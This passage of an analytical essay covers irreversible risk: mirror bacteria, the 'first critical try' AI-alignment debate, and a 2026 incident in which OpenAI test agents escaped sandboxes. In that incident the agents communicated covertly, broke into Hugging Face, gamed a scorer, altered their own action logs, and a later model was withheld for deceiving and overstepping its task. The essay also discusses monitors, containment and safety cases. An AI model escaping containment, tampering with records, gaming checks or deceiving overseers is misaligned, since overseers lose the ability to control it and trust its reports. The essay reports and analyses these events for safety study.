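A loss of 100 leaves the people in the example poorer but able to start other projects, whereas an existential catastrophe would also prevent every later project. If the loss were 1 million instead of 100, starting at once would have an expected value of about −100,000. After waiting for the study, people should proceed only if it misses fewer than about one in 11,000 dangerous projects, since the expected gain of 9 must exceed 100,000 × (1 − *d*).

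If we went further and gave the future infinite value, any chance that the project would cause extinction, however small, would forbid it, and any chance that cancelling it would cause extinction would forbid cancelling it too. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky complained that counting preferences that extend forever gives the future infinite weight and penalises people living now.

People can sometimes avoid putting a value on the future, because waiting and proceeding both risk the same loss. Suppose that introducing a technology now has a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that each year of research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. The technology would also end another danger that has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year. If people wait *n* years, the total risk is approximately

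2% × 0.9ⁿ + 0.1% × n

In this invented example, the risk is lowest after about seven years of waiting, at 1.7 per cent. After twenty years it is 2.2 per cent, which is worse than starting immediately. If people learned nothing from the research, every year of waiting would add to the risk. In practice, the hardest question would be how quickly research reduces the danger.

### Too early to know, too late to change

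People who wait for evidence may find it hard to act on it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this as a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist change. For example, when regulators began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, refiners had already built plants around the additive and carmakers had designed engines for the fuel.

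The benefits of an innovation also tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are often delayed and spread widely. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies this imbalance as a major reason regulation so often comes late. It accepts that the dilemma is real, but describes three situations in which people have still managed risks fairly well.

In many cases the technology is new but the way it causes harm is familiar. A regulator may not understand a new industrial process but can still measure what comes out of the chimney. In nuclear power and aviation, failures are harder to predict, but a limited number of skilled organisations can build several layers of protection into their equipment and training. People have also managed risks better when the danger came from the research itself, before an industry had formed around the results.

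Regulators have often controlled pollution only after it became widespread. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a success only if the environment can absorb the pollution without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Late control of an existential risk would also depend on luck, because it could work only if no irreversible harm happened first.

Because prediction is so difficult, Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could correct later. They should look for errors, make it easy to change course and avoid depending on a single technology. A country that gets all its electricity from one design of power station may have to keep using it even if it proves dangerous. Building several small stations of different kinds would let the country close the dangerous one.

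This advice usually favours waiting when a project could cause permanent harm, because people who decide not to build something can often build it later. But a long ban can also become hard to reverse if experts leave the field or officials lose interest in reviewing it. And if another danger is approaching, people who wait may not get another chance to build the technology that would have stopped it.

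### Mirror life

Scientists have recently had to decide what to do about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses mainly left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

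In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria and published a long technical report on the dangers. Some members of the group had once hoped to make mirror cells themselves. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises their fear that the bacteria could evade immune defences and cause disease in people, animals and plants.

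Immune systems recognise many threats by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Many of the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. NTI's *Risky Business* adds that antibiotics and existing detection tools might not work, and that an accident could release the bacteria even from a carefully controlled laboratory. If they could then multiply in soil or water, it might be impossible to remove them.

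The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the fears were mistaken. In a statement reproduced in JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, members said they could think of no beneficial use that would offset the risks. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these molecules could be useful in science and medicine and do not directly allow anyone to make a mirror organism. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, according to Think Global Health.

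Waiting seems to have unusually few drawbacks in this case. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that creating mirror microbes would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Nobody depends on them yet, so the obstacle to late control that Collingridge described has not developed. If members of the group are right about the lack of benefits, the proposal also nearly meets Gardiner's conditions. It meets only part of Wildavsky's test, because people know a simple remedy but not the probability of harm.

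One objection is that the harm may be impossible because a mirror bacterium might starve, unable to digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat. Members of the group think it could find enough nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Neither side can settle the question by releasing one, and even growing one in a sealed laboratory would create the organism the group fears. Biologists were able to test weakened *E. coli* before relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA, but nobody has a mirror bacterium to test.

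Researchers can still learn from safer experiments, such as exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which are not alive. A strong immune response would be somewhat reassuring, but it would not show how a living organism would behave. Demanding convincing proof of safety may therefore amount to a permanent ban. Wildavsky complained that proving a negative is extremely expensive because it means ruling out one possible harm after another. His objection is serious for a rule covering all new technology, but much weaker when people would lose little by never making the organism.

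Scientists might lose more than they expect by not creating mirror bacteria. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, several people who signed the warning acknowledge that many breakthroughs in biology were unforeseen and depended on scientists' freedom to do research. A narrow restriction limits this loss, because scientists can still study mirror molecules and can reconsider if someone finds an important use for a whole mirror organism.

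However, the narrow restriction is hard to define. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins could be important steps towards a mirror organism, and reports that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. Organisers of the appeal wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of making mirror life. The last two statements could both be true if researchers are making components for other purposes, which is partly why a promise not to build the organism may not be enough.

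In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that further progress could make it cheaper and allow more people to attempt it. BBC Science Focus reports this conclusion and adds that technical obstacles make a mirror cell impossible for now. As researchers overcome these obstacles, scientists' voluntary restraint will offer less protection. One overconfident laboratory could create a mirror cell even if all the others held back (the unilateralist's curse), and people who want to cause harm would not join the agreement.

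Think Global Health calls for lasting policy as well as scientific restraint. Governments could restrict only the last steps towards a mirror organism, which would protect more useful research but leave less time to stop anyone who ignored the rules. Restricting earlier steps would give them more time but would hinder medicine and basic science more. Governments can revise either rule while no mirror organism exists, but if someone makes one and it escapes, they may be unable to correct the mistake.

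## Whether advanced AI must be right on the first attempt

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and biologists can choose not to make one. AI companies, by contrast, are already building powerful systems and replacing them with stronger ones every few months. People therefore have plenty of experience with weaker AI, but they disagree about how much that experience will help with an AI that could do irreversible harm.

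An AI is misaligned if it does not reliably act as its developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "first critical try" to mean the first time anyone runs an AI that could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe if it is misaligned. He argued in 2022 that developers must succeed on that try. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, expanded the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

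### The first critical try

The argument has five steps:

1. Companies will probably become able to build an AI that could permanently take control away from people.
2. If that AI is misaligned when they first run it, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
3. Developers therefore have to make it safe using what they have learned from weaker systems.
4. Weaker systems differ from it in ways that matter, especially because they have no realistic chance of taking control.
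5. A safety method that worked on weaker systems may therefore fail the first time people depend on it.

The first step of the argument needs its own defence. Yudkowsky thinks an AI far more capable than people could do enormous harm through an internet connection, because it could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it, or build a more capable successor. Sienicki and Sienicki would ask why nobody could intervene or recover. Without a good answer, the argument would describe a very bad accident that people could still learn from.

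The fourth step is the most disputed. An AI that behaves well only while it is too weak to get away with anything else would pass the same tests as one that always behaves well. Yudkowsky guessed, without data, that this kind of deception would appear about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, so that half of them would appear only later. If it appeared near the end instead, developers would meet most of the problems before the deception began.

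Yudkowsky thought people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he expected several other developers to be able to build an equally dangerous system within about two years of the first.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers usually cannot repair after launch. The James Webb telescope shows that people can succeed at such a task, but its engineers knew what each part had to do. AI developers train a very large network on examples and tasks, and cannot yet tell from examining the trained network how it will behave in situations not covered in its training.

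### One critical try and many earlier ones

The claim that the first dangerous AI must be safe is close to true by definition, because a try is critical only if people could not recover from its failure. This does not rule out learning beforehand, and Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather a lot of information from weaker systems.

Paul Christiano, who once led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, agreed with Yudkowsky in 2022 that alignment must work on the first critical try. But he complained that Yudkowsky often wrote as if this meant researchers could learn nothing from earlier failures. Christiano thought they could run experiments, study small failures and improve their methods much as other engineers do. However, nothing forces a company to finish this work before it builds a dangerous system. He therefore thought that having only one critical try made the institutional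 problem much harder but had a smaller effect on the scientific one.

The two men disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker AI systems will carry over to dangerous ones. Suppose ten different faults could each make the first dangerous AI fatal, and developers have a 90 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one in weaker systems. The chance that they fix all ten is only 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). If a separate safeguard also has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each remaining fault from causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one rises to 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰). This example uses invented figures and treats the faults as independent, but it shows why someone can expect developers to learn a great deal and still fear a catastrophe.

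### How the design loop fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes four ways trial and error can break down in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022).

Developers may hide problems while trying to remove them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers can either fix the faults or stop the software from reporting them. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, has the same flaw. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This favours answers that look good to the raters, including answers with mistakes they tend to overlook.

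Wentworth considers this method "uniquely terrible" because it makes the remaining problems harder to see. That judgment is too strong if developers also keep some checks out of training, since these can still reveal problems the raters missed. But his point applies to any check that developers train a model to pass.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, which works perfectly. Nobody thinks to ask whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb, so no test reveals the danger.

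Feedback may also come too late, as it did with leaded petrol. An AI that made people slightly worse at reasoning might do so for years before anyone identified it as the cause.

Finally, developers may measure the wrong thing. Wentworth quotes Christiano's example of a voter called Bob. An AI can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because his vote is easy to measure, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. People can improve their measures when they notice such a gap. Christiano expects this to work for a while, but fears that the systems will eventually become too complex for people to notice the gaps.

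### Where safety work does most good

Wentworth concludes that people should concentrate on worlds where the design loop fails. He argues that if trial and error works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway, so extra effort on those worlds achieves little.

The usefulness of a project depends on how much of a danger it can remove, as well as on how large the danger is. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI's problems will be visible enough for trial and error to work. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the problems are visible, because companies may ignore what they see, and 50 per cent if they are not. Visible problems then contribute 6 percentage points to the total risk (0.6 × 0.1), and hidden ones contribute 20 (0.4 × 0.5). A project that halved the risk from visible problems would remove 3 points, while one that cut the risk from hidden problems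 by a tenth would remove only 2.

Wentworth could reply that a company that ignores visible problems has also broken the design loop. That would make his conclusion easier to defend but less useful, because "worlds where the loop fails" would then include ordinary carelessness, which better management could fix. His advice is most helpful as a warning to researchers who work only on problems they can already measure.

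### Gradual progress and outside help

One reason for optimism is that AI may improve gradually. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for releasing weaker systems and learning from them to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Christiano expects that before any AI can overpower humanity, slightly weaker ones will have either transformed research or caused serious harm in more ordinary ways. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, replied to the 2025 book that people will have many chances to get AI safety right before a mistake could end the world, though they could waste them all.

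Yudkowsky and those who agree with him can accept that AI progresses gradually and still expect a sudden change in how much harm a failure does, much as a few extra grams of uranium can start a chain reaction. Early failures also help only if people respond to them before much stronger systems arrive.

Another reason for optimism is that an AI need not be perfectly aligned if other defences hold. Developers can restrict what it can access, monitor it, use other systems to review its actions and keep the ability to shut it down. A single fault would then cause a catastrophe only if every defence also failed. But the defences may not fail independently. Unlike a storm that hits a reactor's safety systems, a capable AI trying to get round its restrictions can search for a combination of weaknesses. The defences together would still have to work against the first AI able to defeat most of them.

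AI may also help with safety work. Yudkowsky doubts this, because he thinks an AI weak enough to be harmless could not do anything decisive enough to stop other developers from building a dangerous one. Christiano replied that no single decisive act is necessary, because aligned systems could speed up safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly enough to change policy, and make it harder for a misaligned AI to gain power.

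People would still have to judge the help they got. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder and gets contradictory advice about a strange powder from two AIs. The lord can't tell which is right without learning a lot of chemistry or running a dangerous experiment. Christiano's answer is strongest where checking a result is much easier than finding it, as is often the case with a mathematical proof. It is weaker for predictions about how an AI will behave when it first gets the chance to take control. The theorems about asking a mentor for help don't solve this problem, because they assume that a safe mentor already exists.

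### Could safety measures make the first failure worse?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that some safety measures may increase the danger, just as equipment that lets a climber get higher makes an inevitable fall worse. They assume that AI will eventually fail, that a more powerful AI will do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let AI become more powerful before that happens.

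The argument depends partly on how much people learn from early failures. Suppose that AI's power rises in eight steps. A failure at any of the first seven is survivable, and a failure at the eighth is final. Let *f* be the chance of failure at each step, and let *r* be the fraction of the final step's risk that remains if people have already had an earlier failure to learn from. The chance of a final failure is

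f × [(1 − f)⁷ + r × (1 − (1 − f)⁷)]

If safety measures cut *f* from 50 to 10 per cent, the chance of reaching the last step without having seen a failure rises from 0.8 to 48 per cent. If people would have learned everything they needed from one early failure (*r* = 0), the measures raise the chance of a final failure from 0.4 to 4.8 per cent. If they would have learned nothing from early failures (*r* = 1), the measures lower it from 50 to 10 per cent. The measures leave the risk unchanged when *r* is about 0.1, so they raise it only if an early failure would have removed more than about 90 per cent of the remaining danger. Even with *r* at zero, measures that cut *f* to one in 1,000 would lower the risk to 0.1 per cent.

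Cappelen and his colleagues assume that failure comes sooner or later, so they would object that this example lets developers stop at the eighth step. But if failure does come sooner or later, the sensible response may be to stop while it would still be survivable, and that is no reason to give up safety measures. Their argument is most persuasive against measures that hide small failures, and less so against a monitor that reveals them, which gives people more to learn from while AI is still weak.

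### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, and confined each agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Some agents escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

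Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group, examined the agents' behaviour. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

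Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon found a way to get the correct answers without doing the work. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

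The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, at least one entry showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples the investigators saw were small, but a safety team that relies on transcripts would need to know this can happen.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before the breach. Its technical report traces the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating in the same way, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

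On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the internal service they were using. OpenAI repaired it, revoked the access they had gained, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found another way to communicate on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the following day.

The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Before the Three Mile Island accident, people at Babcock & Wilcox who recognised the danger similarly could not get a warning to the plants. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

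Meanwhile, training may have been making the behaviour worse. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Unlike a bridge, a model may become more likely to repeat a fault that its developers accidentally reward.

OpenAI ran these tests without its strongest monitoring, which uses AI to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and without the instructions and controls it uses in its products. It later found that its standard product setup could reduce the agents' tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100.

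That figure gives Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne some support. If OpenAI had used the full product setup in its tests, it might not have discovered the tendency until a more capable model overcame the controls. Testing without the controls was a reasonable way to find the problem early, but only if the sandbox contained the model or somebody was watching. A monitor would have let OpenAI see the behaviour without suppressing it.

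The outside investigation leaves important questions open. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they described the agents as often unreliable. Their remit excluded OpenAI's earlier training incidents and planned remedies. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether a developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On a forum page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a commenter criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access American transport accident investigators have. Aviation's experience supports the request, since airlines do not decide which parts of a crash investigators may examine.

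### What changed, and whether it worked

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It tightened its sandboxes and extended monitoring to all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are now expected to stop the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

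OpenAI tested the new system on recordings of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but it is fairly weak evidence because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring.

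A better test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet because of a network configuration mistake. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later, whereas OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice the July incident. After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

The lesson about monitoring therefore seems to have held in September, but containment failed again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the agent had used its access to query a public chatbot. Eighteen minutes was fast enough in that case, but it might be far too slow for an AI that could copy itself elsewhere or do permanent damage in its first few minutes online.

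Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went beyond its task without asking. OpenAI caught the problem in internal tests before the public could use the model. The tests also showed that a newer model can be less well aligned than the one before it, even when its developers are paying close attention.

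OpenAI continued to change its practices in the autumn. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The findings included new ways to escape it. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access and had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

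### Why both sides can claim the incident

People who expect to learn from weaker systems see the July 2026 incident as a survivable failure that revealed a dangerous tendency while AI was still too weak to take control. The agents' written reasoning showed much of what they were doing, and some agents refused to join in. OpenAI lost time and money, published what it had found, and detected the next escape much sooner.

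On Yudkowsky's view, the same events show people failing at an easier version of the problem. OpenAI had weeks of warnings, but after it repaired one weakness and restarted its tests, agents found another within a day or so. These agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. A more capable AI that was trying to fool its developers might leave much less evidence.

The incident does little to settle the dispute, because both views predicted that something like it could happen. Yudkowsky never ruled out trouble from weaker systems, and his critics did not claim that companies would respond perfectly. A lucky escape can also make a danger feel smaller, as Dillon and Tinsley found.

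A more informative test would be how often safeguards built for one generation of AI work unchanged on the next. If they usually do, lessons from weaker systems probably carry over. The early results are mixed, and the monitoring that worked in September may stop working. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that monitoring written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. That would be an example of the problem Yudkowsky describes, in which a method that works on weaker systems fails on stronger ones.

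### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies did. For AI, a safety case for deployment may come too late, since the July incident happened during testing and the September escape happened during training.

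On 14 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company already wrote safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The documents OpenAI was already writing probably fell short of that standard.

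The proposed guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor a model. They include keeping records that agents cannot alter and checking whether models recognise that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide what monitors need to see. This is a direct precaution against Wentworth's first kind of failure. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover how a company or its customers later use the model.

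Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would stop automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. That rule might have helped in July, but on 27 June people responded to an alert and decided to let the test continue. The veto would be useful only if a manager heard about the warning and understood it.

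Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but would not be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted companies to treat an attempted escape as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Nuclear regulators treat accident precursors in much the same way.

A safety case for a dangerous AI also has to rely on evidence from weaker systems, because there is no record of that AI operating safely before its first run. Yudkowsky doubts that arguments from such evidence will hold on the first critical try. As with particle colliders, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger than the estimated risk. A safety case is still useful because developers have to write down why they expect earlier results to carry over, which gives critics a specific claim to test.

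In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman and Brockman suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and making the ability to monitor a model the main condition for passing the first threshold.

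Perplexity is easy to measure, which makes it open to the objection about proxies. Two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in how well they deceive people or break into computers, depending on their later training and the tools they can use. OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, which reduces the problem if those tests cover the dangerous abilities.

Thresholds would also have to bind more than one company, because a careful safety case at one would not prevent a catastrophe if another built the first dangerous AI. OpenAI said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that its September pause hurt it competitively. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Meanwhile, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence,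 says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that leading companies have kept releasing more capable models despite public calls to slow down.
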